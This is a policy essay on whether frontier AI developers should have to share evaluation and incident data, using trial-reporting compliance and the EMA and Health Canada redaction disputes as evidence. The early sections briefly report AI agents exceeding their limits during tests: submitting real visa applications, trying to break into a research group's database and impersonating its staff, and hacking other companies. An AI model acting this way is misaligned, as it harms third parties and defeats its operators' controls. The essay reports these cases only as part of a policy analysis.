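# Should AI developers be required to share evaluation and incident data with one another?

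## What would be shared, by whom and with whom

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They test their models for dangerous abilities, and sometimes a model does something unintended, in a test or in ordinary use. What a developer learns from such incidents could help others avoid the same trouble. Some governments require developers to report the most serious incidents to a public authority. California, for example, requires notice of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. But no known law requires developers to tell one another. Even the EU, which has its own reporting rules, does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026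 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

Whether a law should go further depends heavily on what a developer would have to share and who would receive it. A duty to send rivals the full log of a failed test is very different from a duty to publish a one-page warning, and an argument for one may not support the other.

### What there is to share

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance through biological weapons, cyberattacks or actions outside human control. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Its testers write 200 questions about the laboratory steps at which beginners usually fail and put them to the model with its safeguards switched off. The model answers 150 correctly, while trained virologists average 90.

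That score is an evaluation result. The 200 questions are the test items, and the method includes how the testers marked the answers and how hard they tried to elicit the model's ability. Results are hard to interpret without methods, since a low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that the testers allowed it one attempt and no tools. If test items end up in another model's training data, that model can score well from memory. A question detailed enough to challenge a virologist may also teach something to a reader with bad intentions.

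An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

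An incident report on such an event would give the dates, what the model did, when staff noticed and which safeguard failed. The lesson is much shorter, namely that developers should block an agent's access to the open internet, because an agent that cannot reach its practice site may look for the real one. Such a lesson is usually the easiest thing to share because it can be stated without naming the company, the model or the government department.

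A near miss is an event that did no harm but could foreseeably have become an incident. For example, it would have been a near miss if Anthropic's engineers had found and closed the practice environment's open route to the internet before the test began.

Some real cases are harder to classify. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes one from October 2026, in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for non-existent answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the live one twice. This was an incident by the definition above, because the agents got past a barrier that their operator had put up. It still resembles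 a near miss, since nobody was harmed.

Official and academic definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them, counting all events that "did or could have caused harm". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, separates near misses from incidents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, and a near miss as an occurrence that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An action does not count as uninstructed if an outside attacker tricked the model into it. A law that copied this definition would therefore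 leave out most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards). Yet a rival developer whose model has the same weakness might want to hear about those first.

### Who would share, and with whom

The developer is the obvious choice for a duty to share, because it controls the model and usually keeps the logs, but it does not always have all the facts. Trajectory Labs was running other companies' models, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies in 2026 during a test that an outside laboratory was running. Some relevant events do not involve a frontier developer at all. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A duty that covered only the leading companies would miss such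 an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California faces early in implementing its own law.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. It helps to divide civil society into the general public and vetted researchers, meaning outsiders to whom a developer or an authority gives access to confidential material under set conditions. Four kinds of content and four recipients give sixteen possible duties, and the table shows the good and harm each recipient could do with each kind of content.

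| | Regulator | Competing developers | Vetted researchers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation results** | Decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards | Learn which abilities to look for in their own next model, and how far ahead a rival is | Check whether the scores support the developer's claims | Compare developers, or pick out the model most useful for an attack |
| **Methods and test items** | Repeat the test | Run the same test, or train a model to pass it | Find flaws in the test | Scrutinise the test, at the risk that its items leak into training data |
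| **Incident reports** | Investigate and order repairs | Search their own logs for the same event, or use the report against a rival in the market | Look for patterns across companies | Learn who suffered harm, and sue |
| **Lessons from incidents** | Write them into general rules | Change their own practice | Test whether the proposed remedy works | Warn smaller developers and users |

Sharing between developers is peer sharing, the second column, where the recipients are competitors. Information can also reach competitors by other routes. A developer might report to a clearinghouse, which checks reports, removes sensitive details and passes the lessons on. Or it might publish the information for anyone to read, including its rivals. The American guidance leans towards publication. Its three reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information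 publicly, with no separate practice for sharing with competing developers.

### Reporting to an authority and sharing among companies

People often use "incident reporting" and "information sharing" interchangeably, which causes confusion. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) clearly distinguishes the two. It is an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which six large companies exchange safety findings under a voluntary agreement. Incident reporting is a one-way notice to an authority after a defined event, and is usually required by law. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among several parties, and it can take place before anything goes wrong. For example, a developer that finds a new way of extracting dangerous chemistry information from its model can tell the others before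 anyone has used it.

A government can have strict incident reporting and no information sharing if it keeps the reports to itself. The US government has recognized this gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.

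The two mechanisms compete over near misses. The Frontier Model Forum holds that voluntary channels generally suit them better, because a broad legal duty would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and because companies will say less to one another if a candid remark can trigger an obligation to report. GovAI instead recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The Forum's preference is unsurprising, since its members are the companies that would bear such a duty, but its worry about volume is reasonable. A narrow definition of a near miss would partly address it. The harder problem is that companies may not volunteer near misses that outsiders would otherwise never learn of.

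### Why a company shares too little

An example with invented numbers shows why developers might not disclose what they find voluntarily. One of five competing developers discovers a flaw in its testing procedure that the other four probably have too. Disclosing the flaw would bring the company 5 units of harm, in staff time, legal review and embarrassment, and 2 units of benefit, in goodwill and useful advice. The four rivals would gain 3 units each, because they could fix the flaw before it caused them trouble.

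Disclosure would benefit the disclosing company by 2 and each of the other four companies by 3, but the disclosing company would bear the entire burden of 5. It stays silent because it would lose 3 (2 − 5 = −3), even though the five companies together would gain 2 + (4 × 3) − 5 = 9.

Reciprocity alone does not solve this. Suppose each of the five companies holds one such lesson. If all disclose, each pays 5, gains 2 from its own disclosure and saves 12 from the others' disclosures, ending up 9 ahead. But a company that stays silent while the other four disclose ends up 12 ahead. Each does best by using the others' lessons and disclosing none of its own, and if all do this, none of them gains anything.

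The companies could escape the trap without a law by forming a club and expelling any member that does not contribute. Membership would be worth 9 and exclusion nothing. But members cannot see what a company has withheld, so one that reports nothing may be hiding a great deal or may have had little to report. A legal duty to share has the same problem unless somebody has the power to inspect.

Another option is to reduce what a company loses by disclosing. According to INSA, a US intelligence and national-security association, companies that exchange data on cyberattacks generally leave out intellectual property, their own losses and anything that could identify them if the data leaked. If similar omissions cut the disclosing company's loss from 5 to 1, it would gain 1 overall and would not need to be compelled. Even if the less detailed data saved each rival only 2, the five companies would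 still gain 9 in total.

Nobody knows how large the real quantities are, but the saving to rivals appears to be greater than zero. Matias and Zhang report that after OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a test in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had been undiscovered or undisclosed. Both kinds matter to the calculation, because an undiscovered incident suggests what a warning is worth to a rival, and an undisclosed one shows that a company kept silent.

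The model fits some events better than others. When an AI agent attacks somebody else's website, the site's owner may well publish, so the company behind the agent gains little by staying silent. Neely attributes the candour of Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI to the certainty that the other side would publish. Near misses and internal evaluations have no outside witness who could publish them, so they are likely to be under-shared the most.

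The arithmetic also leaves out several things that are important to the case for a law, including the advantage that disclosure gives rivals. If the details also reveal how the company trains its models, and each rival uses them to take 2 worth of business from it, the company's loss grows from 3 to 11. The five companies together still gain 9, because the business only moves between them. The larger loss makes voluntary disclosure less likely, which strengthens the case for compulsion up to a point. But a company that must share whatever it finds has less reason to look, so requiring companies to share may achieve little unless they are also required to test.

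The risk of misuse is a reason to limit sharing. If a disclosure leaks and exposes the public to an expected harm of 10, the developers' gain of 9 becomes a net loss of 1 to society. This calculation leaves out the public's benefit when a rival avoids an accident, so the net effect depends on what is shared and how many people see it. It is dangerous to share a jailbreak that still works with many people, but not a reminder to disconnect test machines from the internet.

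Sharing incident data can also expose developers to liability. A candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer observes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Lawmakers can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, which is protection from liability or penalty for those who report or share under set conditions. But people injured in an incident may lose evidence or compensation as a result.

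### Why clinical trials are the main comparison

Other industries have faced the same problem, and medicine has the longest public record of governments trying to solve it by compulsion. Drug companies test their own products, much as frontier developers test their own models, and they have similar reasons to withhold unwelcome results. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union responded with duties to report trial results. Regulators in Europe and Canada later released clinical study reports, the full accounts of drug trials that companies submit to them, which often run to thousands of pages. These measures have been in force long enough for researchers to count how many companies complied, examine what they redacted and reanalyse the data that was released. The central difference from peer sharing in AI is that trial data went to regulators and the public, and competitors saw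 only what the public saw. The medical record can therefore show whether a legal duty gets safety data out of reluctant companies. It offers much less evidence about confidential exchange between rivals, which is how developers would have to share any AI finding too dangerous to publish.

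## How far companies obeyed US and EU laws on reporting trial results

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to publish their results. Of the results due by September 2019, sponsors had filed about 41% on time, and about 64% including late filings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, put the share filed, late or not, at about 70% in 2026. It had listed no fines by July of that year. Companies complied more often than universities, and large sponsors far more often than small ones.

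### What the American law requires

In the US, the duty to report comes from section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. It normally falls on the trial's sponsor, the organisation that initiates the study and has authority over it, and applies equally to companies, universities and government bodies. Within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, the sponsor must register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website run by the National Library of Medicine. It must then file summary results there within a year of the "primary completion date", the day of the last participant's final check for the trial's main outcome. If that check is on 1 March 2025, the results are due by 1 March 2026, even if researchers are still following patients for other outcomes.

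The summary of a trial's results must cover the main and secondary outcomes, deaths from any cause and all serious adverse events, according to *Clinical trial registration and reporting* (Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues, 2018), a survey of American academic organisations.

The law applies to trials with a link to the United States in which researchers assign participants an FDA-regulated drug, biological product or device. It excludes phase 1 trials (small early tests of safety), feasibility studies of devices and all observational research. Its reporting requirement therefore did not cover most of the 500,000 or more studies on the registry in July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025).

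For ten years, outside researchers could not reliably tell which trials the Act covered. A Final Rule, in force since January 2017, resolved most of this uncertainty and extended the duty to report results to products the FDA had not approved. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018. A sponsor still seeking approval for a product, or for a new use of one, can delay publication by certifying this before the deadline. The delay also keeps the results from competitors for longer.

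The rule exempted trials of unapproved products if the trials had ended before January 2017, even if the FDA later approved the product. In *Seife v. HHS*, a case against the US health department, a federal court in New York rejected that exemption on 24 February 2020. The consultancy Certara pointed out that some records that had counted as compliant could now count as violations. Sponsors had waited more than twelve years to learn what the Act required of these trials. A law on AI incidents could easily create similar uncertainty, because its central terms are still unsettled.

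### What a year's delay could cost

The maximum fine is $15,107 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $15,107 for each day that a violation continues after a 30-day grace period, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The grace period starts when the FDA notifies the sponsor. Suppose the FDA writes on the first day that results are overdue and the sponsor files them a year late. The daily fine then runs for 335 days, and the most the sponsor could owe is:

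$15,107 + (335 × $15,107) = $5,075,952

If the FDA never writes, the daily fine never starts, however late the results are.

In practice, the FDA first sends a "pre-notice", which gives the sponsor 30 days to respond. If it still finds a violation, it issues a public notice of noncompliance, which RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, says starts another 30-day period. The agency generally intends to seek a fine only after that.

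The FDA has rarely enforced the US reporting law. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the agency had issued 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices of noncompliance since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's public list of the eight notices, two of which went to individual doctors, showed no fine against any recipient. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

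The FDA has deliberately limited its enforcement. One of its analysts told DeVito and his co-authors in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance and concentrated on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, later petitioned the FDA to enforce the law more strictly. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

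The FDA has become more active in 2026, mostly by sending reminders. On 30 March it messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack the required results or had not completed the registry's quality check. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

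Patel (2021), in *Clinical Trial Data Reporting*, argues that weak enforcement leaves sponsors in a prisoner's dilemma, like the five imaginary AI developers in the earlier example. Congress had passed a law to change sponsors' incentives, but the threat of a fine has little effect because nobody expects to pay it.

### How many trials reported

*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) was the first large count. It used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were highly likely to fall under the Act. Only 13.4% had reported within a year. That figure understates companies' compliance, because a check on a sample suggested that 45% of the industry-funded trials had no duty to report. Medical Xpress (2015) gives industry's on-time rate in the study as 17%. If none of the exempt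 trials reported on time, the rate among industry trials required to report would be 17 ÷ 0.55, or about 31%.

DeVito and his co-authors could use the Final Rule's clearer definitions. They downloaded the whole registry on 16 September 2019 and, after excluding 666 trials with permission to delay, found 4,209 whose results were due. Many late sponsors were not very late, since half of the trials had reported within 424 days of completion, 59 days past the deadline. But the on-time rate had stopped rising in July 2018, and 1,523 trials still had no results.

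The European Union's rules were simpler. A 2012 European Commission guideline required sponsors to report results within 12 months of a trial's end for almost all drug trials on the EU Clinical Trials Register, which goes back to 2004. Sponsors had until 21 December 2016 to comply. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined the register in January 2018 and found results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials whose results were certainly due.

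The true European reporting rate was probably lower. Another 3,270 finished trials had no completion date, so the researchers could not tell whether their results were due, and only 722 had posted any. If all of these trials were due, the overall rate would drop to about 41%. A sponsor could keep a trial out of the count by leaving its completion date blank. US law deals with this better because it makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their entries.

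The latest US figure is from 2026, when the FDA announced that 29.6% of trials highly likely to be covered by the reporting law had no results on file.

| Count | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trials ending 2008–2012 (Anderson and colleagues) | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| EU register, January 2018 (Goldacre and colleagues) | 7,274 | not measured | 49.5% |
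| US registry, September 2019 (DeVito and colleagues) | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| US registry, 2026 (FDA) | not given | not given | 70.4% |

The steady rise in the American rows overstates the improvement in reporting. The first row includes many exempt trials, and sponsors had longer to report the trials in the last row. No trial under the Final Rule was more than about 20 months overdue in September 2019, whereas some had been due for eight years by 2026. A rise from 64% to 70% is small for such a long period.

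Results missing from a registry may still have been published in a journal. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials, not all of them covered by the Act. Only 46% had summary results in a registry, but 69% had been published in journals. Registries matter more for company trials. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (2025) looked at trials that were never published in a peer-reviewed journal and found registry results for 63.4% of the industry-sponsored ones, compared with 1.8% of the rest. This is some of the best evidence that registries make public company data that journals would not have published, although it does not separate the effect of the law from that of companies' own policies.

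### Companies, universities and small sponsors

Companies reported results more reliably than universities in both the EU and the United States, even though they have the most money at stake. On the EU register, commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of their due trials and non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%. The gap was smaller in the United States. After adjusting for other features of the trials, DeVito and his co-authors found that a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a university or similar sponsor. If a university had a 30% chance of reporting on time, a company with a comparable trial would have a chance of about 57%. The US government had the lowest rate, reporting on time for 31.4% of its own trials.

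The sponsor's size mattered even more. Goldacre and colleagues divided the European trials into four groups by how many trials the sponsor ran. The reporting rate was 77.9% among the largest sponsors and 18.4% among the smallest. The American study found a similarly large difference.

People disagree about why sponsors fail to report results. Marty Makary, who was FDA commissioner when the agency sent its reminders, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, think that most failures are administrative, and cite missed deadlines, staff turnover, unclear responsibility and sponsors that no longer exist. Companies comply better than universities, but one would expect them to do worse if concealment were the main cause. A large company can also afford a department that tracks deadlines, unlike a hospital researcher with one trial.

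But concealment probably explains part of the remainder. DeVito and his co-authors found that company trials were more likely than university trials to stay unreported once a deadline had passed. Perhaps companies report the results they are willing to share by the deadline, and the trials left unreported include results they would rather withhold. Those trials may also include some from bankrupt firms, and the registry doesn't show which is which.

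Frontier AI developers resemble the large trial sponsors in that they have legal departments and few excuses for missing a deadline. A reporting duty limited to them would probably achieve better compliance than the American average. But even the largest European sponsors had not reported results for more than a fifth of the trials that were due. A high compliance rate would not be very reassuring if the unreported results contained the most alarming findings.

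### What made sponsors report more

The law had some effect, although the threat of a fine cannot explain much of it, since none has been imposed. Reporting rose sharply as the one-year deadline approached, especially among companies. Formal notices also seem to get recipients to comply. UAEM concluded from government records that the notices had been highly successful, although it examined only five.

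Companies risk more by disobeying when they need something from the regulator. A company that applies for approval of a drug must certify to the FDA that it has met the registry requirements. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined the trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2014. Sponsors had reported results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the Act's requirements, and for all 41 that came under them. The first figure is low partly because the registry had no section for results before the Act. Even so, the second is far better than the rate found in any general count of trials, which suggests that a reporting duty works best when a company's next product depends on meeting it. An AI law could use the same leverage only if developers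 needed permission to release a model.

Publicity is a second explanation for improvement. Researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute run a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA did not publicly track compliance itself. The tracker names each late sponsor, counts the days overdue and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. A companion site covers the EU register. Publicity alone does not seem to have achieved much in the United States, where the share of trials reported on time was flat from July 2018 to September 2019, while the tracker was running.

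British universities faced stronger pressure. In January 2019 the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to more than fifty universities and public bodies, asking them to post their missing drug-trial results on the EU register by the summer. The chair also announced a public hearing where institutions that kept failing to report would have to explain themselves. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) used the European tracker to follow 20 universities. Their average reporting rate rose from 29% in October 2018 to 91% in June 2021.

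The average overstates the change, because several universities had only one or two trials due in 2018. Together, the 20 universities had posted 119 of 232 due results (51%) at the start and 737 of 796 (93%) at the end. The number of posted results still rose sixfold in under three years, without any fines.

The prospect of a parliamentary hearing probably accounted for much of the British universities' improvement. The tracker named universities all over Europe, yet Keestra and colleagues cite an average rate of just 28% at 26 major European research institutions, so being named was evidently not enough. The British universities also changed little beyond what the committee had asked for. By October 2020 they had posted results for only 10.2% of their trials on the American registry, which the committee's letter did not mention. Almost none of those trials came under the American law, so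 the universities had neither the legal duty nor the political pressure to report them there. Campaigners and academics were pressing the universities throughout, and the study cannot separate their influence from Parliament's.

All these methods depend on registration. A sponsor must list a trial near its start, so anyone can later see that the results are missing. A duty to share AI evaluations would need a similar list of tests that developers had begun, or nobody could calculate a compliance rate. Developers cannot register incidents and near misses in advance, so neither a tracker nor a parliamentary committee would know which developers to pursue among those that reported nothing.

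### Filing on time and filing well

The compliance rates measure only how often sponsors filed something. DeVito and his co-authors counted a trial as reported even if its results were still in the registry's quality check, and they did not assess the contents of the results. The law penalises false or misleading entries, but checking filing dates cannot detect them.

The evidence on the content of registry entries is mixed. DeVito and his co-authors cite earlier research that found the entries were generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than the matching journal articles. But *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only half of the completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect, or a test of its statistical significance, for the first main outcome. Readers can sometimes calculate these from the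 figures for each group of patients. Trials that left out the analysis seemed much less likely to have had a statistically significant result, which suggests that the omissions were not random.

An AI developer could comply just as minimally, by filing a test score on time without the details of method needed to interpret it. Drug regulators can often check a summary of trial results against the full clinical study report, because they hold both. Regulators in Europe and Canada have had to decide whether anyone else may read those reports, despite companies' claims that they are confidential.

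## Disputes over redaction in Europe and Canada

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates new drugs for the EU, publishes clinical study reports but lets companies black out commercially confidential passages. In the first year, it rejected about three-quarters of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and the redactions it accepted affected about one page in 10,000. The EU's highest court has supported the agency's refusal to treat whole reports as secret. Canada adopted similar rules in 2019, months after a researcher won a court case against its health department. But reviewing the reports takes a lot of staff time, and when the EMA had to move to another country, it stopped publishing reports on most drugs for almost five years.

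### Two routes to a trial report

Anyone can ask the EMA for a document it holds. The agency presumed that the documents in a drug application were confidential until 2010, according to *Europe's drug regulator wins court backing for data transparency policy* (Dyer, 2020). Under Policy 0043, which it adopted that year, it considers each request separately and can release a document with some passages blacked out.

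Under Policy 0070, which the EMA adopted in October 2014, the agency publishes clinical reports on a website without waiting for a request. It does so once it has finished with an application, even if the company has withdrawn the application. The policy covers applications submitted since January 2015, and the first reports appeared in October 2016. The agency planned to publish individual patient data in a second phase, but as of July 2018 it had not decided when that phase would start, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018).

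Drug companies use both routes heavily. They sent the EMA 336 of the 732 document requests it received in 2025, while academics sent 137, according to EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026). In a 2017 survey of the website's users, 62% of the 131 respondents worked in the industry or advised it, and some said they were monitoring competitors. The survey was small and voluntary, but its results are consistent with the request figures. Publishing trial reports therefore also shares them with rivals, who have the expertise to use them.

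### How a company asks for a redaction

EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers* (2025) sets out the current procedure under Policy 0070. While the agency is evaluating the drug, it sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to agree to the list or explain why a document should not be on it.

The company then marks the passages it wants to hide and justifies each one in a table. It must also confirm that it has checked whether the information is already public, according to LexBlog. For most new drugs, this package is due no later than 30 days after the EMA's scientific committee gives its opinion on the application. A company unsure what the agency will accept can send samples beforehand and get an indication.

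The EMA first checks that the justifications are complete, then accepts or rejects each proposed redaction and sends its conclusions in a letter. The company prepares a final version that follows those conclusions. The review can take up to 84 days, and publication is due within 120 days of the committee's opinion, according to *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024), a presentation by the head of the EMA team that does this work.

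The agency defines commercially confidential information as anything not publicly available whose disclosure "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. For example, a company that wanted to hide the details of a laboratory test would have to explain what a rival could gain from them, not just call the test proprietary.

A company that still disagrees can ask the EU's General Court to suspend publication of the disputed passages. Meanwhile, the EMA publishes the report with those passages hidden, so a lawsuit over one paragraph doesn't delay the thousands of other pages. The EMA replaces this version once the court has ruled on the suspension.

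### The companies' lawsuits

The first big cases were about releasing documents on request. AbbVie and InterMune, two American drug companies, sued the EMA in 2013 to stop it from releasing trial documents about their products. The General Court issued orders temporarily blocking the release, but the Court of Justice, which hears appeals from the General Court, overturned them later that year. AbbVie dropped its case in 2014 after agreeing on redactions with the agency. InterMune's case also ended without a ruling on whether clinical study reports are confidential.

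The courts answered that question in two later cases. In the first, an unnamed drug company asked the EMA for a clinical study report on Translarna, a PTC Therapeutics drug, according to cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*. The agency agreed to release the report with some redactions. PTC sued, arguing that the EMA should have presumed the entire report confidential. In the second, MSD Animal Health made a similar argument about toxicology reports on a veterinary drug.

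Such a presumption would have reversed the burden of proof by requiring someone else to show why a passage should be released, rather than requiring the company to show why it should stay secret.

The General Court ruled against both companies on 5 February 2018, and they appealed. In September 2019 Gerard Hogan, an Advocate General advising the Court of Justice, sided with PTC. *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (Bore, 2020) reports that this surprised many observers. The Court of Justice rejected his advice and dismissed both appeals on 22 January 2020.

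To keep a passage secret, a company must now show that releasing it would create a risk of concrete harm to its commercial interests. PTC and MSD had not shown this. EMA summarized the judgments as holding that transparency is the rule and exceptions must be narrow.

The Court held that the EMA did not have to presume confidentiality, but it left open whether an agency may do so. *We Can Only Presume* (2021), an academic case note, describes the law on such presumptions as still "shrouded in mist". The companies lost partly because the EMA wanted to release the reports, and an agency that preferred to keep them secret might have had some room to do so.

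The EMA's list of its court cases shows that litigation has continued. Teva sued in December 2024 because the agency had refused some of its proposed redactions to documents about scientific advice. The General Court declined to suspend the release in March 2025 and held a hearing on the main case in February 2026. In December 2025, Biohaven argued that an entire report on its withdrawn drug application should stay secret while patent proceedings continued. People who want more disclosure have also sued the EMA. One applicant challenged its decision to release only part of the documents on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. The agency released more data during the case, and the court dismissed the rest of the claim in November 2025. The applicant has appealed.

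### How much stayed secret

The EMA has published redaction figures for the first year of Policy 0070 and for COVID-19 medicines. The COVID-19 figures come from presentations by Quigley and EMA (2023).

| | First year (2016–2017) | COVID-19 medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with published reports | 54 | 46 |
| Company proposed commercial redactions | 28 | 7 |
| EMA accepted at least one | 19 | 3 |
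| Pages with accepted redactions | 134 | 21 |
| Share of all pages | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the first year, companies proposed to redact 454 pieces of information, and the EMA accepted 109 of the proposals (24%). It found that 216 of the 345 rejected proposals lacked sufficient justification and 172 (50%) concerned information that was already public, with some proposals falling into both groups.

Most of the accepted redactions concerned how to make or test the product, or what the company planned next. The largest group, with 39, covered the exact amounts of the ingredients, while 24 covered laboratory methods and 18 covered future development plans. An AI developer's closest equivalents would be its training methods and its plans for the next model, and an account of an incident can often leave both out.

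Companies proposed commercial redactions in 52% of the applications in the first year but only 15% of the COVID-19 applications. They may have learned that weak claims fail, since the agency now tells them it does not expect clinical reports to contain any confidential information. But the COVID-19 group included new variants and boosters of the same vaccines, so it is not a typical sample.

The 0.01% figure may make the reports look more complete than they are. The average application in the first year ran to about 24,000 pages, so a company could hide something important with little effect on the percentage. Companies can also keep sensitive material out of a report when they write it. A senior official at Janssen recommended this as the safest course, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*. AI developers could respond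 to a sharing duty in the same way, by writing less detailed incident reports, which would leave their own engineers with less to learn from.

### Redactions to protect patients

Companies must also anonymise the reports, and this has removed far more safety information than commercial secrecy has. A clinical study report usually contains case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients who died or suffered serious harm. They help readers judge whether the drug was the cause. Companies completely blacked out the narratives in 27 of the 38 first-year applications that had narratives to anonymise. In 11 applications they hid adverse reactions throughout the reports.

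Companies can protect patients in less destructive ways. Suppose a report gives each participant's sex, country and exact age, and only four participants match on all three. Somebody who knows that a neighbour with those details took part has a 1 in 4 chance (0.25) of picking out the right record. If the company replaces exact ages with ten-year bands, the matching group might grow to 20 and the chance would fall to 0.05. That is below the EMA's recommended limit of 0.09, and the medical details can stay in.

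In the first year, only four of the 54 applications included a calculation of this kind. In 2025, companies used one, at least in part, for 48 of 92. The agency's current guidance also says companies should not black out whole narratives by default, and must justify doing so in exceptional cases.

The EMA polices anonymisation less strictly than commercial secrecy. It comments on a company's anonymisation and expects changes, but issues no formal decision. A company could use privacy as a pretext for hiding unwelcome details, although the agency's figures do not show whether any company has. The same problem arises with AI incident logs that contain users' conversations, because the details that explain the failure may also identify the user.

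Since 2025 the guidance has also covered temporary redactions for blinded trials, in which participants or researchers do not know who is getting which treatment. Publishing interim results could reveal the treatment assignments and spoil the trial, according to EMA's *Summary of changes to the External guidance* (2025).

### Suspension and restart

Brexit forced the EMA to move from London to Amsterdam, and the agency cut back publication to protect its core work. It stopped publishing new reports at the end of 2018, and the pandemic then prolonged the interruption, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. It still published reports on COVID-19 medicines during this time.

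The agency resumed publication for drugs with new active substances if the scientific committee gave its opinion on them in September 2023 or later. In May 2025 the agency extended publication to major new uses of existing drugs and to all new applications except those for generics and similar copies. It published 2.4 million pages from 92 applications that year.

The suspension left a large backlog of unpublished reports. In November 2024 Quigley proposed publishing these older reports only on request, because working through them all would take too many resources. But the EMA closed 475 requests in 2025 and had not started another 421, which alone would take almost 11 months at that rate.

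### Health Canada and the Doshi case

Canada's dispute was about the conditions under which a researcher could see the data. Vanessa's Law, a 2014 statute, lets the health minister disclose confidential business information to people who work to protect or promote health, if they will use it for that purpose. In early 2016 Peter Doshi, an academic who studies drug regulation, requested trial data on three human papillomavirus vaccines and two influenza drugs. One of the drugs was Tamiflu. Outside researchers had already questioned its benefits after reading its trial reports.

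Health Canada eventually agreed that Doshi met both conditions but still insisted on a confidentiality agreement, according to BMJ's *Precedent pushing practice* (2018), an account from Doshi's side. Doshi refused to sign, the department denied the requests, and Doshi went to court.

Doshi won in July 2018. In *Doshi v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), the Federal Court found Health Canada's blanket confidentiality policy unreasonable because it conflicted with one of the aims of Vanessa's Law. According to Smart & Biggar's *First judicial consideration of Vanessa's Law*, the court ordered Health Canada to release the complete clinical study reports and the electronic datasets, including data on individual participants. This was more than the EMA publishes under Policy 0070.

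The case matters for AI because confidentiality agreements are an obvious way for developers to share sensitive findings. An agreement can protect a company's secrets while letting a rival fix a flaw. It works much less well for independent researchers, who need to publish their evidence so that others can check it. A law could therefore reasonably set different terms for developers and independent researchers.

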